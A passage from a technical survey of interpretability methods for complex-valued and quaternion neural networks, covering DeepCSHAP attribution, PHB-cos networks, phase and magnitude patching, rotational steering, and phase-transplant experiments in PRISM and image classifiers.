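In the example with two cancelling inputs, the first layer computes s = z₁ + z₂ = 0.1 and the second computes |s|². The second layer's partial contributions are 0.01 for the real part and 0 for the imaginary part. Dividing 0.01 by 0.1 gives m_R = 0.1, and m_I, the derivative with respect to the imaginary part, is 0. The first layer passes these multipliers on unchanged, so the two inputs contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09, which are the exact Shapley values.

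Steps 3 and 4 are the ordinary chain rule for the real and imaginary coordinates, written in complex notation. For linear layers and CReLU, running real-valued DeepSHAP on the stacked coordinates and adding the two scores of each pair therefore gives the same result as the new method. The new method matters for operations that mix the real and imaginary parts, such as modReLU, taking a magnitude, and complex max pooling, which keeps the number with the largest magnitude in each patch. Eilers and Jiang give a separate algorithm for this pooling.

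### The effect of putting the real part first

Adding the real part before the imaginary part is an arbitrary choice, and it can change the result. Suppose a network outputs |z₁ + z₂|, with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 4i, so the output is 5. The real part of the sum comes from z₁, and adding it first raises the output from 0 to 3. Adding the imaginary part, which comes from z₂, then raises it from 3 to 5. DeepCSHAP therefore gives z₁ a share of 3 and z₂ a share of 2.

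Rotating both inputs by 90° gives z₁ = 3i and z₂ = −4. The output is still 5, but the real part now comes from z₂, so z₂ gets a share of 4 and z₁ gets the remaining 1.

| Method | Shares of z₁ and z₂ | After rotating both by 90° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCSHAP | 3 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 and 3.2 | 1.8 and 3.2 |

Averaging over both orders would fix this case, but the attributions can still change with rotation. After a rotation of 45°, the averaged version gives z₁ a share of 0.84. Integrated gradients gives the same answer at every angle, provided one adds the scores of each input's real and imaginary coordinates.

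In a modReLU network, the phase of each hidden unit is arbitrary, so DeepCSHAP's input scores can depend partly on these phases. The problem is smaller in a CReLU network because CReLU acts on the real and imaginary parts separately, which fixes the axes. The order of the two parts doesn't affect CReLU, only operations like max pooling. A quaternion version of DeepCSHAP would have to choose among 24 possible orders of the four components.

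### Tests on digits and radar images

Eilers and Jiang first tested the methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small complex-valued network with CReLU and max pooling, which reached 88% accuracy, compared with about 92% for logistic regression. For images of one digit, such as an 8, they used each method to find the pixels that most favoured the 8 over another digit, such as a 3. They then zeroed up to 20% of the pixels and measured how far the network's log-odds shifted.

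DeepCSHAP produced the largest shift. Gradient times input and integrated gradients came fairly close when the score was the sum of the real and imaginary parts. Using the magnitude as the score gave much worse results for every method except guided backpropagation. This is unsurprising because the test rewards finding pixels that favour the 8 over the 3, and a magnitude doesn't show which digit a pixel favours.

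The heatmaps could easily have misled someone who judged them by eye. Only two methods, DeepCSHAP and the magnitude of gradient times input, focused visibly on the digit, and the second did poorly in the masking test. Multiplying by the input removes the black background, so the digit shows up whether or not the network relies on it.

MNIST images are real, so the experiment is only weak evidence about attribution to complex inputs. The second experiment used complex radar images from S1SLC_CVDL, a collection of 276,571 patches of 100 × 100 pixels, each with two polarization channels and one of seven labels, such as forest or water. The images are too noisy for a person to judge a heatmap. Eilers and Jiang therefore trained a complex 18-layer network to take two patches at once and name the class of both, which it did with 93% accuracy. When a method explains the label of one patch, its attributions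 should fall on that patch. They scored each method by

(total attribution on the correct patch) / (total attribution on both patches),

so 0.5 means that both patches got equal amounts, and a score above 1 means that the other patch counted against the label.

DeepCSHAP did best. Methods that used the gradient's magnitude had median scores around 0.5, no better than a uniform heatmap. Using the sum of the real and imaginary parts gave medians around 1 for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation did poorly in every version.

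The gap between 0.5 and 1 is partly due to how the score is calculated. Random signed values tend to cancel when added over thousands of pixels, while random magnitudes add up equally on both patches. The score also doesn't distinguish support from opposition. A method that assigned −1 to the correct patch and 0 to the other would score −1/−1 = 1, as if it had done well. A better test would report the totals for the two patches separately.

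Eilers and Jiang also checked two properties that Shapley values should have. DeepCSHAP never gave a share to an input that was already at its baseline, and its shares added up to the output with an average error below 0.003% of the typical output. These checks support the chain rule and the code, but they can't determine how to divide the output, since the shares in the example above add up to 5 whether they are 3 and 2 or 1 and 4.

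Eilers and Jiang compare DeepCSHAP only with their own adaptations of gradient methods, which is the main weakness of both experiments. They explain that no other methods for complex networks existed, and that testing a real-valued method on a different, real-valued network would mix differences between methods with differences between networks. But the same complex network can be rewritten in real coordinates, and one could then estimate Shapley values by sampling subsets of the inputs, always including or excluding the two coordinates of each input together. This would be a fair comparison and would also show how much the order of the real and imaginary parts matters in practice. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published it.

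### Later work on complex inputs

In *Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Migus (2025) tested two standard tools, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, on a complex-valued network. The modReLU network had 16 hidden units and classified pairs of complex numbers with 92.7% accuracy. Migus selected inputs for which its predictions were uncertain. One was fragile, since a change of size 0.005 flipped the predicted class. Another was robust, since no change up to 0.02 along the tested directions flipped it. At both points, both tools ranked the real part of the second number in the pair as the top feature. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered inputs, scored this feature −0.303 at the fragile point and −0.293 at the robust one. SHAP scored it 0.206 and 0.242, respectively.

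Migus takes this as a failure of LIME and SHAP, but neither tool measures how close an input is to the decision boundary, and inputs at very different distances from it can have similar attributions. A fairer criticism is that both tools scored the real and imaginary parts as separate features, so their results depend on the choice of real and imaginary axes.

Migus proposes instead fitting a degree-4 polynomial to the difference between the two class scores near an input, then expanding its solutions in fractional powers. Large coefficients are supposed to indicate fragile inputs. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between the polynomial and the network was only 0.05 to 0.32 across five inputs. One likely reason is that the polynomial leaves out the constant and linear terms, which usually matter most close to a point. Another is that it uses z without z̄, and such a polynomial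 can't be real-valued unless it is constant.

The coefficients also don't distinguish the two points. The largest fourth-degree coefficient is about 2.9 × 10⁷ at the fragile point and 3.1 × 10⁷ at the robust one. Migus's comparison lists 9.5 × 10⁴ for the fragile point, from the smaller of its two expansions. Even that value would suggest that the robust point is more fragile.

Two other papers apply complex gradients to real-valued networks. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to complex inputs so that it can attribute a prediction to the frequencies in a signal. The paper derives the exact attribution for a network with one convolution, a ReLU and an average. If the input is a single cosine of amplitude a, and the filter amplifies that frequency by a factor b, the frequency's attribution is ab/π. This is correct, but the test is easy because the attributions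 must add up to the output and only one frequency is present.

*Through a Steerable Lens* (2025) uses the Wirtinger gradient to explain image classifiers. The method converts an image into complex coefficients for patterns of different sizes and orientations, finds how each coefficient should change to favour a class, and applies mainly the change in phase. Changing the phases moves edges and shapes, while changing the magnitudes mostly alters contrast, so the resulting images show which differences in form the classifier responds to. The same approach would work on a complex-valued network, but its usefulness would depend on whether the information lies in phase or magnitude. Kumar recommends checking this by training real-valued models on phase only and on magnitude only.

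The choice of baseline also makes it difficult to attribute an output to phase. An all-zero input has no phase, so moving from zero to the actual input adds magnitude and phase together. Isolating phase requires a baseline with the same magnitude and a different phase, or an average over many phases. In *Perturbing the Phase*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang use a related idea to test robustness, with attacks that target the phase of the inputs.

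### Gradients for quaternions

Quaternions make the ordinary derivative even less useful. For f(q) = q², the ratio is

((q + h)² − q²)h⁻¹ = q + hqh⁻¹ + h.

The middle term is q rotated about an axis set by h, so the limit depends on the direction of h. Every complex polynomial has a derivative, but according to *Quaternion Derivatives* (Xu, Jahanchahi and colleagues, 2014), the only quaternion functions with an ordinary derivative are those of the form ωq + λ, or qω + λ if one divides by h on the left.

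The HR calculus extends Wirtinger's approach. Mandic, Talebi and colleagues (2023), in *The HR-Calculus*, explain that it treats q and three relatives, −iqi, −jqj and −kqk, as separate variables. Each relative keeps the real part and one imaginary part of q and reverses the signs of the other two. Four variables are necessary because a quaternion has four components. For q = r + xi + yj + zk, the derivative with respect to the conjugate is

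∂f/∂q* = ¼(∂f/∂r + i ∂f/∂x + j ∂f/∂y + k ∂f/∂z),

and it points in the direction of fastest change when f is real. For |q|², it is ½q, which points straight away from zero.

The usual product rule fails in the HR calculus. It would give 2q as the derivative of q², but the definition gives q + Re q. The generalized HR (GHR) calculus of Xu and colleagues fixes the rule by rotating the imaginary units. The derivative of a product fg is f·∂g/∂q plus a second term, which is the derivative of f taken with gig⁻¹, gjg⁻¹ and gkg⁻¹ in place of i, j and k, then multiplied on the right by g. For q², the first term is q and the second is ¼(q − iqi − jqj − kqk) = Re q, so the sum matches the definition.

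Attribution rarely needs these rules. Xu and colleagues show that when f is real, as a class score is, the left and right versions of the HR derivative agree. The derivative then combines four ordinary partial derivatives into one quaternion, and standard software already computes these partial derivatives from the real form of the network. Multiplying each by its component of the input and adding the four products gives a score that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. For a colour image, this gives one score per pixel, combining the three colours.

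### PHB-cos networks

Another approach is to build a network that supplies its own attributions. Lopez and colleagues did this for parameterized hypercomplex and quaternion networks by adapting B-cos, a method for real networks. In their PHB-cos layers, the output for an input h and a weight vector w of length 1 is

(w·h) × |cos(h, w)|^(B−1),

where cos(h, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. B = 1 gives an ordinary linear layer. Lopez and colleagues use B = 2, which shrinks the output when h and w point in different directions. The output can never exceed the length of h, and it reaches this limit only when the two are perfectly aligned. Training the network to give high scores to the correct class therefore pushes its weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

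For a given input, each cosine factor is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are scaled by these numbers. MaxOut, the only other nonlinearity, keeps the larger of two candidate outputs, which amounts to choosing a row. The layers have no biases, so the product of their matrices is a single matrix that fully accounts for how the image maps to the class scores. The row of this matrix for a class is the explanation, and multiplying it by the input gives each pixel's contribution to that class.

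This matrix depends on the input, and a ReLU network can be written in the same form. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that a ReLU network's weights generally don't have the same interpretation, because nothing pushes them to align with the input. *B-cos LM* (2025) notes that the corresponding explanations for ordinary networks tend to be noisy.

Even with perfect alignment between the matrix and the output, the explanation doesn't predict what happens when an input changes. Take h = (3, 4), w = (1, 0) and B = 2. The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The explanation assigns all of this to the first input and nothing to the second. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because h then lines up with w. The explanation leaves out the second input's suppression of the output because it treats the cosine as fixed.

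PHB-cos works entirely on the expanded real weights. It scales each row of the real matrix to length 1 and computes one real cosine per row. In a quaternion layer, the four rows that produce one output quaternion generally have different cosines with the input, so the method scales the four components by different amounts. The resulting matrix no longer follows the Hamilton product. The explanations are valid for the real coordinates, but they don't describe the network in terms of quaternion magnitudes or angles.

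A complex network would allow a closer adaptation, which no one appears to have tried. It would replace the real cosine with |wᴴh|/(‖w‖‖h‖), which scales the real and imaginary parts of an output by the same number. Like modReLU, this would preserve phase symmetry, and the whole network would reduce to one complex matrix for each input.

Lopez and colleagues tested PHB-cos on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and on Kvasir, which has 500 images in each of eight categories of digestive-tract findings. All the networks were versions of DenseNet121, a standard image classifier. The B-cos versions take six input channels (red, green, blue and the inverse of each) so that the explanations can show colour. The quaternion version needs two more channels as padding because its channel count must be a multiple of four.

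| Network | Parameters | Imagenette | Kvasir |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 5.7 million | 94.06% | 90.75% |
| Quaternion | 1.8 million | 93.86% | 88.13% |
| Parameterized, n = 3 | 2.5 million | 94.52% | 90.63% |
| Real B-cos | 11.3 million | 92.94% | 87.38% |
| Quaternion B-cos | 2.7 million | 92.41% | 84.38% |
| PHB-cos, n = 3 | 3.8 million | 92.99% | 87.75% |
| PHB-cos, n = 6 | 1.6 million | 93.15% | 83.75% |

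Adding B-cos lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points on Imagenette and by 2.9 to 3.8 on Kvasir. The B-cos networks' accuracies on Imagenette are too close to rank with confidence. The network with n = 6 matched the real-valued one there with about a seventh of the parameters. On Kvasir it fell 3.6 points behind, and Lopez and colleagues suspect it was too small for the task.

### Where the explanations point

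Lopez and colleagues built 500 grids to measure how well the explanations locate objects. Each grid is a 2 × 2 arrangement of images from different classes, chosen from those the network classified correctly and most confidently. For each class in a grid, they measured what share of the positive attribution fell in the correct quarter. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

On PHB-cos with n = 6, the network's built-in explanations located the images much better than LIME or Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap by summing a late layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients. This is good evidence that the built-in explanations are more precise than these two alternatives, at least on confidently classified images. The comparison doesn't include a real-valued B-cos network, so it can't show whether hypercomplex layers help or hurt localization.

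Grad-CAM's poor result may also be weak evidence about hypercomplex networks, because the tool has problems in real-valued ones too. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network that provably can't use part of its input image, yet Grad-CAM highlighted that part. Most related methods did the same, except HiResCAM. Phase symmetry, at least, isn't an obstacle, because when Grad-CAM is applied to the stacked real and imaginary channels of a complex layer, the heatmap depends only on dot products between gradients and activations, and rotating a channel's phase doesn't change these.

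Lopez and colleagues also claim more broadly that parameterized hypercomplex networks attend to the area around an object as well as to the object itself. They base this on inspecting explanations for individual neurons and classes. In an early layer, a neuron in the real network responded to a patch of red, while a neuron in the network with n = 3 responded to red next to blue. In a late layer, the real network's truck neuron emphasized the tires, while those in the hypercomplex networks included more of the truck's structure. On Kvasir, the network with n = 3 highlighted a region around the findings that doctors would look for.

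CRP (concept relevance propagation), which traces an output back through chosen internal channels, showed a similar pattern. On a picture of a church, it highlighted the area around the points of the roof in a hypercomplex network and the shape of the church in a real-valued network. The CRP tests used different networks, 50-layer ResNets trained on the full ImageNet, because DenseNet would have needed a special implementation. This gives the claim some support from a second architecture, but the CRP pictures can't be compared directly with the others.

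The claim is plausible but untested, since these are selected examples and Lopez and colleagues didn't measure how much attribution falls outside objects. In their quaternion network, the early neurons looked most like those of the real network and the truck neuron fell somewhere in between, so hypercomplex multiplication alone doesn't seem to produce the effect. The effect could also be partly due to size, since the real B-cos network has three to seven times as many parameters as the others.

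One could test the claim on images with outlined objects by measuring the share of each image's positive attribution that falls in a band just outside the outline, then comparing real and hypercomplex networks with equal parameter counts and several random seeds. Blurring or replacing the band would show whether the networks rely on it.

More recent B-cos research has stayed with real-valued networks. *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing image classifiers by removing their biases, raising B from 1 to 2 and fine-tuning them, which avoids training from scratch. *B-cos LM* does the same for pre-trained language models, and *B-cos GNNs* extends the method to networks that process graphs. The conversion should also work for a trained parameterized hypercomplex network, because PHB-cos treats such a network's layers as real matrices, but no attempts seem to have been published.

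## Patching and ablating phase and magnitude

Attribution estimates how much an activation affects the output, while activation patching tests this directly by changing the activation. A complex activation has both a phase and a magnitude, and changing only one can have a very different effect from changing both.

### Whole-value, phase-only and magnitude-only patches

Suppose a unit has activation h_A when the network processes input A, and h_B when it processes input B. A researcher can patch the run on A in three ways:

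- replace the whole value with h_B
- replace only the phase, which gives |h_A| · h_B/|h_B|
- replace only the magnitude, which gives |h_B| · h_A/|h_A|

The three can disagree completely. Suppose the network's output is |1 + h|², where the 1 comes from another unit, and let h_A = 1 and h_B = −3.

| Patch | Unit's value | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Whole value | −3 | 4 |
| Phase only | −1 | 0 |
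| Magnitude only | 3 | 16 |

Patching the whole value has no effect here because the effects of the unit's phase and magnitude cancel. A researcher who ran only this ordinary patching experiment would wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't matter.

Phase-only and magnitude-only patches pass the rotation test for phase symmetry, because h_A, h_B and the patched value all rotate together. But in a shared stream that allows any unitary transformation, the result of a phase-only patch depends on the choice of coordinates.

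Ablation, which removes information without supplying any from another input, is harder for phase than for magnitude. Researchers often ablate a unit by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Magnitude has a natural zero and a meaningful average, but no phase is neutral. Setting every phase to 0° fails the rotation test. If a unit's phase is spread evenly around the circle, its average activation is zero, so replacing the activation with that average also removes the magnitude. Random phases, or phases shuffled between inputs, avoid both problems. A unit in modReLU's dead zone outputs exactly zero and has no phase to copy, so researchers also need a rule for those cases.

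The same formulas work for quaternions. In that case, h_B/|h_B| is a unit quaternion that holds both an angle and an axis, and one could patch either alone.

### Steering by adding and by rotating

Steering changes activations in order to push a network's behaviour in a chosen direction. The usual method adds a fixed vector. In a complex network, one can instead multiply by e^{iθ}, which turns the phase by θ. The table compares the two for activations of magnitude 2:

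| Activation | After adding 2i | After multiplying by e^{iπ/4} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, at 0° | 2.83, at 45° | 2, at 45° |
| 2, at 90° | 4, at 90° | 2, at 135° |
| 2, at 270° | 0 | 2, at 315° |

Adding the same number turns one activation, doubles another and deletes the third. Multiplying turns all three by 45° and leaves their magnitudes alone.

To rotate one feature and leave the rest of a layer unchanged, take its direction d, a complex vector of length 1, and compute

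h′ = h + (e^{iθ} − 1)(dᴴh)d.

Rotating a feature's phase multiplies the component of h along d by e^{iθ}. In the object-discovery models, this would directly test whether phase assigns features to objects. If it does, rotating a triangle's features to the phase of a nearby square should make the network treat the two shapes as one object. Rotation can't strengthen a feature or introduce one that is absent, so doing either still requires scaling the component or adding to it.

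Researchers often compute the steering vector they add as the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. In these models, this method fails if the property's phase varies evenly around the circle, because both averages are then zero along d.

Rotation is also possible in real-valued networks. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates language model activations within a fixed plane and shows that adding a vector with the norm held fixed is a special case of this rotation, limited to turns of less than 180°. The method requires choosing the plane's second axis, whereas in a complex network that axis is i·d, the direction d multiplied by i.

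In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven real-valued language models. Linear probes for concepts such as sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, and probes given only the length stayed near chance. But when they steered strongly towards a concept, making the activation 20% longer at the same angle improved the model's predictions of ordinary text, lowering perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the effect on the concept. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.) So a quantity that carries almost no information about a concept can still affect how well the network works.

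### PRISM's filters without their phase

The causal experiments by Yıldırım and Yücedağ use versions of PRISM trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. In two trained models, they changed the complex numbers in each layer's filter and left all other weights alone. One model uses modReLU and a normalization that preserves phase. The other, which they call unconstrained, uses CReLU and standard layer normalization. Before any change, their perplexities were 6.06 and 5.80. The table gives the factor by which each change made the results worse:

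| Filter | modReLU model | CReLU model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phases kept, all magnitudes set to 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| Magnitudes kept, all phases set to 0° | 153 | 173 |
| All phases reversed in sign | 245 | 139 |
| Phases shuffled | 160 | 161 |
| No filter | 328 | 78 |

Yıldırım and Yücedağ write that the phase-only filters retain more than 95% of performance, which doesn't fit these factors. If the factors are ratios of perplexity, as the rest of the paper suggests, perplexity rises by 41% and 51%, to about 8.5 and 8.8. The training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by 19% and 23%. The claim is defensible only as a comparison with the damage from keeping only magnitudes. That factor exceeds 1 by 152, and the smaller phase-only excess, 0.41, is 0.3% of that. Phase-only filters do far less damage than magnitude-only filters, but the harm is still noticeable.

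A shift filter shows why removing phase is destructive. Shifting a sequence of four tokens by one place multiplies its four frequencies by 1, −i, −1 and i. These numbers all have magnitude 1, so the filter is unchanged if we keep only their phases, but it no longer shifts the sequence if we keep only their magnitudes. Reversing the signs of the phases shifts the sequence the other way. The phases of a filter largely determine which positions it draws information from. The large factors are therefore good evidence that PRISM needs its filters to combine words from the right positions, as any language model must, but weaker evidence that the meaning of a word is stored in the phases of its activations.

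In the CReLU model, keeping the magnitudes was worse than having no filter (173 against 78). These factors evidently don't measure how much information each part holds, since even uninformative magnitudes should do no worse than a constant. The conditions for phase and magnitude also don't match, because Yıldırım and Yücedağ shuffled the filters' phases but only flattened their magnitudes.

Yıldırım and Yücedağ's experiments on activations are closer to patching. In the CReLU model, scrambling the phases at a single layer made results 72 to 205 times worse, while scrambling the magnitudes made them 1.1 times worse. In the modReLU model, scrambling the phases made results about 2,000 times worse. They conclude that both models carry information mainly in phase, even though CReLU doesn't preserve phase. They add that magnitude may still matter elsewhere, for instance in the gates and in the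 real-valued path that bypasses the complex encoder.

Scrambling the phases may damage the CReLU model partly by activating units that are normally silent. CReLU outputs zero when the real and imaginary parts are both negative. In one layer, 94% of the units met this condition more than 60% of the time. With random phases, they would meet it about 25% of the time, so scrambling probably activates many of them. Phase would then matter because it determines which units are active, and ordinary ReLU networks also depend on which units are active.

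A further test on the translation model is less informative. Yıldırım and Yücedağ scaled all the filters down to about 74% of their size, with some added noise, and the model kept 97% of its COMET score. They take this as evidence that the model relies on phase, but uniform scaling also preserves the relative magnitudes, so the model could be relying on those instead.

### Transplanting phase between images

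Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, took the Fourier transforms of two photographs and combined the phases of one with the magnitudes of the other. The result looked like the photograph that supplied the phases. In June 2026, PRISM's first author moved this experiment inside image classifiers. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, used 2,488 pairs of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and proceeded as follows:

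1. Run two images of different classes, A and B, up to a chosen layer.
2. Give each of A's activations the phase of the matching activation from B, and do the reverse for B.
3. Finish both runs and record whether each prediction matches the image that supplied the phases, the one that supplied the magnitudes, or neither.

PRISM2D, an image version of PRISM, is the only complex-valued network of the four. For the others, phase means the sign of each activation. (Yıldırım also tried the phases of a Fourier transform taken across the image grid.) These are the results by the last block:

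| Network | What was transplanted | Accuracy on unaltered images | Prediction follows the donor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM2D (complex, Fourier filters) | phase | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet (real, Fourier filters) | sign | about 78% | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 (real, attention) | sign | about 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 (real, convolutions) | sign before ReLU | about 93% | 88% |

These rates are close to the maximum, because a network can't be expected to recognize the donor more often than it recognizes unaltered images. In PRISM2D, the prediction already followed the phase donor 76% of the time at layer 2, and the magnitude donor less than 1% of the time. Swapping Fourier phases in the raw pixels moved the prediction to the donor only about 14% of the time.

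Transplanting signs between ResNet's blocks had no effect, which at first made ResNet seem like an exception. But the blocks end in a ReLU, so their outputs have no negative signs to transplant. When Yıldırım intervened just before the ReLU, late blocks followed the donor up to 88% of the time. Yıldırım calls this a sign code that ReLU hides. More plainly, the sign before a ReLU determines whether a unit is on or off, and the set of active units identifies the object. After the ReLU, the same information is in the magnitudes, because inactive units are zero. Accordingly, replacing ResNet's magnitudes with averages reduced accuracy to near chance. Whether a network appears to use sign or magnitude can therefore depend on whether the researcher patches before or after an activation function.

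The study includes several controls:

- Random phases reduced PRISM2D's accuracy to about 2%, where chance is 1%.
- Replacing each magnitude with its average over a batch of images, while keeping the image's own phases, left accuracy near 78%. ViT stayed above 90% in the corresponding test.
- The correlation between two images' magnitudes stayed near 0.6, so the magnitudes did still differ between images.
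- With A's magnitudes fixed, taking the phases from a third image, C, made PRISM2D predict C's class 76% of the time at layer 2 and 84% at layer 9.
- In ResNet, swapping only the spatial average of each channel just before the final pooling step moved the prediction 93% of the time. This mostly checks that the method works, since the pooling step passes on nothing except those averages.

Two of the third-image results are odd. At layer 9, PRISM2D predicted C's class 84% of the time, but had predicted B's only 76% of the time in a test built the same way. The 84% is also higher than its accuracy on unaltered images. GFNet still predicted B's class 12% of the time after C had replaced B, even though nothing from B was left in the activations. Differences in difficulty between the images might explain PRISM2D's result, but wouldn't easily explain GFNet's.

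The paper's introduction also reports that setting every magnitude to 1 reduced accuracy to chance, although this keeps every phase. If that is right, the network needs magnitudes with a typical pattern as well as the phases, though the magnitudes can come from other images.

### Why the two kinds of damage are unequal

These experiments compare changes of very different sizes. Suppose the real and imaginary parts of a layer's activations are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. Their magnitudes r then follow a Rayleigh distribution, with

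E[r] = σ√(π/2) and E[r²] = 2σ².

Shuffling the magnitudes among the units, while keeping each unit's phase, pairs every magnitude with an unrelated one. For a large layer, the cosine similarity between the original and the shuffled activations is about

E[r]²/E[r²] = π/4 ≈ 0.79.

Randomizing the phases multiplies each term of the dot product by the cosine of a random angle. These cosines average to zero, so the expected similarity is 0. Shuffling magnitudes moves the activations by about 0.66 times their length, while randomizing phases moves them by about 1.41 times. Shuffling magnitudes has a smaller effect because magnitudes are always positive, so any two sets of them are somewhat alike.

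| Change | Expected similarity, complex layer | Expected similarity, real layer (phase = sign) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set all magnitudes to one value | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Shuffle magnitudes, or take them from another image | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Randomize phases or signs | 0 | 0 |

The same numbers appear in older work on signals. Oppenheim and Lim cite Kermisch's analysis of phase-only holograms, in which the original object contributed about 78% of the reconstructed image's light and degradation contributed the rest. This fraction is again π/4, the square of the 0.89 in the table. They also cite a calculation that phase must be stored with 1.37 more bits than magnitude to keep the error equal. *Statistical Interpretation of the Importance of Phase Information* (2007) proves that the inverse Fourier transform of random magnitudes tends towards a single spike, with every other component going to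 zero. No such result holds for random phases. Giving a picture random magnitudes therefore blurs it with something close to a single point, which leaves it recognizable.

A classifier that makes no special use of phase shows what this means for the transplant. It has 512 complex units and a random template for each class, and it picks the class whose template has the largest real dot product with the activations. An image of class B produces B's template exactly. When B's phases are combined with A's magnitudes, the activations have a similarity of about 0.79 with B's template, while their similarity with A's is within a few hundredths of zero. The prediction therefore follows the phase donor essentially every time. It also follows a third donor, stays the same when the magnitudes are replaced by their averages, and falls to chance when the phases are random. The magnitudes are also enough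 to identify the class, since each template has its own pattern of them, but the read-out doesn't use them separately.

Yıldırım's main results are therefore what one would expect from any network with a dense signed or complex code and a roughly linear read-out. They do rule out some alternatives, such as a network that stores identity mainly in magnitudes, which would have failed with average magnitudes, as ResNet did after its ReLUs. The 14% for raw pixels also shows that similarity alone doesn't determine the outcome, because a network may handle an unnatural input badly however close it is to a natural one. The results don't establish that the networks have learned to put information in phase rather than magnitude. Neither do the figures of 72–205 and 1.1 in PRISM, nor the finding in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) that removing or shuffling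 phase harms a language model's long-context predictions.

### A matched experiment

None of Yıldırım's controls equalizes the size of the changes. The magnitude correlation of 0.6 addresses only the simpler objection that the magnitudes might be the same for every image. The third-image test shows that the prediction depends on which image supplied the phases, which is also true of the template classifier. Yıldırım proves that the similarity between the altered activations and the phase donor's activations equals the similarity between the two images' magnitudes, and observes values of 0.7 to 0.8, close to π/4. Yıldırım argues that the changed prediction is what matters, and leaves to future work a cleaner test that resamples magnitudes at a fixed similarity.

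Eilers and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison in their work on adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that do the most harm. They attacked real and complex classifiers of radar and prostate MRI images by changing only the phases, only the magnitudes, or both (combined attacks), moving each complex number in the input by no more than a fixed distance. Magnitude attacks were generally the least effective. On the radar data, multi-step phase attacks reduced the classifiers' scores to zero at a limit of 0.01, which combined attacks never did. A combined attack can make every change that a phase attack can, so its weaker performance must come from the search procedure, and the strength of the phase attacks may partly reflect how easy they are to optimize. Real-valued networks were also highly vulnerable to phase attacks, which suggests that much of the sensitivity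 comes from the data and the task. Because the attacks changed only the inputs, they provide little evidence about hidden layers.

A matched experiment on a hidden layer would be easy to run. Rotating each phase by a random angle within ±67° gives an expected similarity of 0.79, the same as shuffling Rayleigh magnitudes, and both operations preserve the vector's length. In a real-valued layer, flipping a random 18% of the signs matches the 0.64 from shuffling magnitudes. Activations in trained networks are rarely normally distributed, so the researcher should measure the similarity that shuffling produces in each layer and adjust the angle to match. It would be better still to plot damage against similarity for changes of different sizes, and to include random changes that affect phase and magnitude together. In the template classifier, matched changes reduce the correct score equally. If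 PRISM2D lost much more accuracy from rotating phases than from shuffling magnitudes at the same similarity, that would be evidence that phase has a special role in it.

Yıldırım's sign transplants should also be repeated in randomly rotated coordinates, because the axes of ViT's residual stream are largely arbitrary, and so are the signs of its individual coordinates. If the prediction still followed the donor about 91% of the time, the result would concern the direction of the whole vector, and "sign code" would be a misleading name for it. The split into phases and magnitudes fits PRISM2D's architecture better, because its filters act on each channel separately, which leaves each channel's phase free to rotate but doesn't allow channels to mix.

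Any such experiment should also measure more than the predicted class, because Aparin and Gaintseva's result on vector length shows that a change can leave the prediction intact and still damage the rest of the model's output. Their design of varying the length while holding the angle fixed would carry over to complex layers, except that the magnitudes there form a pattern across units and can't be summarized by one number.

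## Circuits built from rotations in language models

Patching can show that a component matters, but not how it works with other components. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a circuit analysis of a fully complex-valued network. But many ordinary language models multiply complex numbers in their attention layers, and some of the best-understood circuits in real-valued networks work by adding angles.

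### Rotary position embeddings

An attention layer compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. Many Transformers encode position with rotary position embeddings. These group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treat each pair as a complex number, and multiply it by e^{iθt} at position t. For a query q at position t and a key k at position s, one pair adds

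Re(qe^{iθt} · k̄e^{−iθs}) = Re(qk̄ · e^{iθ(t−s)})

to the attention score, so position matters only through the distance t − s. Each pair has its own fixed θ, from one radian per token in the fastest pair to roughly a ten-thousandth of that in the slowest.

Suppose θ is 30° and qk̄ has magnitude 1 and phase −90°. The pair then adds 0 to the score at distance 0, 1 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 9. The phase of qk̄ determines the distances at which the pair adds most to the score. The separate phases of q and k are arbitrary, because rotating both by the same angle leaves qk̄ unchanged.

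Ablating a single real coordinate is misleading here too. If a researcher zeroes one coordinate of a pair after the rotation, the pair's contribution becomes a product of two cosines. This product equals half the original contribution plus a term that depends on t + s, so the ablation introduces a dependence on absolute position that the intact pair does not have.

### Modular addition as rotation

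Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer Transformer does it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). In complex notation, the algorithm for a + b modulo p is:

1. Represent a and b as e^{iwa} and e^{iwb} for several frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. The network stores the real and imaginary parts as cosines and sines.
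2. Multiply them to get e^{iw(a+b)}.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

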